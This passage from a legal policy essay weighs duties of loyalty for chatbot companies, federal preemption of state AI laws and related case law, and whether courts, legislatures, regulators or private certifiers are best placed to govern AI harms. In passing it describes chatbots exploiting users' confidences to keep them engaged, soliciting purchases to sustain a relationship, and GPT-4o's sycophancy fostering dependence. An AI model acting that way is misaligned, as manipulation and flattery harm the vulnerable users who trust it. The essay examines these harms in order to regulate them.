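Lawyers, doctors and trustees must not use a client's trust for their own gain. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe similar duties because people have to trust them with sensitive information. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their proposed duty would bar companies from designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them.

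Such a duty best fits the lonely man's case. He could argue that the company used what he told his chatbot to keep him talking, and that this harmed his friendships. He would not need to prove a false statement or a diagnosable illness.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users stay online. Unlike a doctor, who does not usually earn more by keeping a patient ill, an advertising company earns more from compulsive use. Balkin answers that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a statute could put users first. This resolves the legal conflict, but companies would still have a financial incentive to violate the duty, and someone would have to enforce it.

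What loyalty requires is also unclear when a person wants incompatible things. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Similarly, the lonely man wanted sympathy in the evening and may also have wanted friends. A court that always favoured wishes like quitting or making friends would be deciding how adults should live. A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty by banning specific kinds of disloyalty. SB 1119, for example, requires companies to stop chatbots from soliciting gifts or purchases to keep a relationship going.

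### Would Congress override the states?

Technology companies have asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning to replace them with a federal rule. Their best argument is that developers release the same model nationwide, so the strictest state can set the rules for everyone. States reply that Congress has done little to protect people from these harms.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

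Two later drafts would leave states less power to regulate AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address catastrophic risks. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

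In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Nobody had published the text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The duty would concern catastrophic risks, so it would not cover harms such as depression caused by a chatbot. If the bill also displaced laws such as SB 1119, people with the harms discussed here would lose protection.

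Whether preemption would also stop ordinary negligence and product liability suits depends on the statute's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller had killed a woman, and the federal boating statute overrode any state "law or regulation" on equipment. The Supreme Court held that this phrase did not cover her husband's common-law claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a medical device statute overrode state "requirements", and the Court held that this word did cover common-law claims, so a patient whose heart catheter had burst lost his claims over its design.

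The House draft's phrase is closer to the boating statute's. Negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI, so the Raines' suit would probably survive. OpenAI could reply that a verdict against its training methods regulates development in practice. Even an explicit exception for lawsuits might not protect the suit. The statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) had such an exception, but the Court still rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the claim conflicted with a federal plan to phase in airbags. Of the three proposals, the AI LEAD Act protects the states most clearly, since it would displace only conflicting state law and would let states adopt stronger rules.

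### Courts, legislatures, regulators or private certifiers?

Some lawyers would leave the law to develop case by case. Judges can apply old principles to new facts without waiting for a legislature, as Judge Kuhl did in Kaley's case. But they can do this only in cases that reach a ruling, and companies keep settling the important ones, as they did in *Garcia*. Supporters of this approach can fairly answer that legislation has been unstable. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and California began rewriting SB 243 within a year.

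Durbin and Hawley want the legislature to write the liability rules. Durbin predicts that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Their law would remove legal obstacles for people who know what harmed them, but it would do much less for the many who never find out or who cannot prove that a feed made them ill. Penalties for each affected child, as in SB 1119, partly solve this problem because a prosecutor can collect them without proving what caused each child's illness.

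A regulator could act before anyone is hurt, which is why Ramakrishnan and others favour required testing. If the law set targets for AI systems, officials would have to decide what a good feed or conversation looks like, and could lock a bad answer into law. A regulator could instead require companies to measure their systems' effects. A rule requiring OpenAI to test for sycophancy and publish the results could have exposed the problem in GPT-4o while leaving the company to decide how to train it.

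Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that government agencies can adapt quickly enough and proposes private certification. Developers of the most advanced systems could opt into oversight by a government-authorised private body. Those certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over users' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, and they would oversee whole companies rather than individual models, since companies update their models almost weekly.

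Competing certifiers may be tempted to win customers by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball anticipates this and includes government oversight and other safeguards. Even if those worked, the plan fits proxy goals poorly. Someone who becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot has not misused it, so the plan's protection against misuse claims would not cover their case, and the developer would gain little from having the chatbot certified for sycophancy. But the woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her could lose her claim, because a court might well call that misuse.

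Ball designed the plan mainly for physical harm and property loss, and it leaves civil rights and consumer protection law in place. Certifiers could also check for algorithmic bias, but Ball says developers would then need protection from civil rights suits. People scored by a tool like Workday's would lose the lawsuit that might reveal how it scored them, in exchange for a private body's assurance that it had scored them fairly.
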